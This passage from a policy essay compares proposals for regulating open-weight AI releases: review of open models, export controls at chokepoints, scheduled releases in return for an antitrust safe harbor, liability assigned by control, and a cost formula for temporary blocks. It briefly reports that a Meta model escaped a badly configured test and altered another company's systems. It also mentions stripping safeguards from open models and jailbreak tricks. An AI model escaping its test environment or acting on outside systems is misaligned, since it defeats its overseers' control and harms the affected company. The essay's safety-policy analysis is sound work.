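None of these governments requires a company to get approval before publishing the weights of a dangerous model, although an order would no longer work after publication.

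### One review for open and closed models

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that the federal review should cover both open and closed models. He accepts that banning open models in general is "a terrible idea", but argues that publishing a model's weights shouldn't excuse a company from reducing foreseeable risks. His best example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a badly configured test and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, which would apparently exempt that version from the review.

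Critics reply that reviewing an open model is useless because people can remove its safeguards, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models by distilling or fine-tuning them. That is true but a weak answer, since a host can ban a customer who does it. A better answer is that reviewers should test altered copies with the safeguards removed, so the results still apply if people remove them after release.

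They also say that banning a model that failed its review would stop only law-abiding companies. MacCarthy points out, however, that people mostly get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face and run them on computers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. A ban would push a dangerous model towards the dark web, where ordinary users rarely go.

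MacCarthy's argument is convincing for casual misusers and for very large models that few people can run at home. It is much weaker for compressed models that fit on a laptop, and it has almost no force against a foreign government. He concedes that offshore computers are the real gap and hopes that China will cooperate on narrow technical dangers. He thinks the United States would have more bargaining power if it made safety checks a condition of access to its market. But the developer of a free download earns little from that market directly, so losing access may matter less to it than to a company that sells subscriptions.

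### Export controls where control remains

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at chokepoints where someone can still block access. Based on the earlier sections, these are probably advanced chips, rented computing power, the accounts that rivals use to distil hosted models, and weights that have not yet been published.

The objections differ by chokepoint. Controls on chips slow down every use of AI in the countries they cover, including medicine. Checking who rents computing power raises costs and threatens privacy. It isn't clear that using a hosted model counts as an export, and the June directive shows how a rule about foreigners can cut off everyone. American officials have also considered limiting American companies' use of Chinese open models. That would take the models away from the people least likely to misuse them, while the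 files would remain available to others.

### Open releases on a schedule

The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, is mostly worried that too few American developers publish open models. Its paper *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese open models accounted for 41% of downloads on the site in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. It also cites a 2025 American government evaluation in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8% for American models.

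Leading AI companies want protection from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against theft and distillation. The proposal would give them this "safe harbor" if they promised to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

The independent evaluation is the best part of the plan, because it happens before a model is published, which can't be undone. Companies could also publish models a generation behind their best, which would add little to what people can already download. But a schedule puts pressure on the evaluators. If a company has promised a model by June, and developers have built their plans around it, somebody has to be willing to stop the release in May. The rule should specify what happens then, for example that the company can publish an older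 model and keep its antitrust protection. That protection also carries a risk, since competitors that meet to discuss security can easily make agreements about other things. The institute concedes that the models would have to be strong enough to compete, safe enough to publish and no help to copiers, and that few models may meet all three conditions.

### Blocking only on clear evidence

Dries Buytaert would allow a release to be blocked only as a last resort, with clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would help. *Responsibility follows control* compares AI with cars, where governments set safety standards for manufacturers, license drivers, limit their drinking, and can close a bar that breaks the rules. For AI, he would make developers responsible for testing and release, hosting sites for the origin and integrity of files, companies that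 build products for what the model is allowed to do, and users for deliberate misuse. He once favoured an approval process like the one for medicines, but gave that up because regulators approve a drug for particular uses and a general model has no set list of uses.

This spreads the work sensibly, and it gives people who are harmed better defendants to sue than the developer alone. A company that connects a bookkeeping model to its customers' accounts, for example, is easy to find and sue. The scheme has a gap when a criminal uses a homemade product built on a model file from a friend. The developer's decision to publish was then the only point of control, so by Buytaert's principle the developer is responsible.

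How much evidence of harm regulators should need to block a release depends on the stakes. By the confidence formula above, a model that might do 999 times more damage than good is too dangerous to publish at a 0.3% chance of harm, which is far short of clear evidence. But a government that may block releases on a 0.3% suspicion could also use that power against a competitor of a company it favors. It therefore makes more sense to require clear evidence for most releases, and to put the burden of proof on the developer for a short, published list of harms that can kill very large numbers of people.

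### A rule for each cell

The grid in the opening section sorts releases by whether the developer can still correct them and whether anyone can repair the harm. The assignment below is a proposal that draws on the economics above, and no government has adopted it.

| | Patchable release | Unpatchable release |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that someone can repair | **Liability.** No approval. | **Liability**, mostly for the companies that build products with the model. The developer publishes its tests and a contact for reports. No approval. |
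| Irreversible harm | **Monitoring and staged access.** Quick incident reports, and a power to withdraw. | **Approval** before anyone outside the company can keep a copy, with staged access until then. |

The shop whose chatbot invents a discount doesn't need a regulator. The victims know who harmed them, the shop can easily afford to compensate them, and a court can order it to do so. The downloaded bookkeeping model is similar, except that nobody will sue over 40 euros, so a consumer authority or a group claim has to replace individual lawsuits. Requiring approval before release would be a mistake in both cases because it would delay useful products to prevent losses that money can repair.

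For harms such as a clinic sending a diagnosis to the wrong person, the regulator should focus on limiting how long faults last. It can set deadlines for reporting incidents, require developers to practise switching to an older model, and allow access to widen only as fast as the provider can detect faults. Liability still helps here, since hosts keep records and victims can find the hosts.

A hosted model should also need approval before release if it could cause a catastrophe in a single incident or if its weights are poorly guarded. Because weights can be stolen before there is any release to approve, the regulator should also set a security standard that applies during training.

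Regulators should require approval before release for only a small group of models. Most open-weight models can't do much irreversible harm that older ones couldn't, and a developer could avoid the requirement by showing that an altered copy of its model is no more dangerous than models that were public on a fixed date. Requiring approval for new image models would do little to prevent fake nude pictures, because older models already make them. Criminal law and duties on the websites that spread the pictures are better tools, and regulators should require approval only for models that make the abuse much easier.

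For the remaining models, the regulator would block publication for a limited time if

added chance of disaster × damage > benefits lost during the block

Suppose publishing a model would be worth 200 million euros a year more than hosting it, and a comparable open model will probably appear in four months. Blocking publication until then would cost about 67 million euros. If a disaster would do 20 billion euros of damage, the regulator should block publication only if publishing now would raise the chance of that disaster by more than about 0.33 percentage points.

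Nobody can measure such a chance precisely, so the rule must specify whether a developer may publish when the tests are inconclusive. A developer should test altered copies before publishing. If it has tested them properly and the result is unclear, that should count against publication for harms on the short list and in favour of it for all other harms.

Each block should expire after about as long as open models usually take to catch up (four to seven months for hacking), unless the regulator can show that the danger remains and that blocking still helps. The regulator also needs a deadline, perhaps eight weeks, after which anything not on the list is approved automatically. Otherwise, officials could stop a release by not deciding.

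The rule does not bind developers in countries that haven't adopted it. A regulator can still require hosting sites and cloud companies in its jurisdiction to refuse a model that has failed the test, which keeps it from casual misusers. If the model is already circulating abroad, blocking domestic copies mainly hurts domestic defenders. In that case, the regulator should stop blocking it and send the test results to the people who have to repair their systems.
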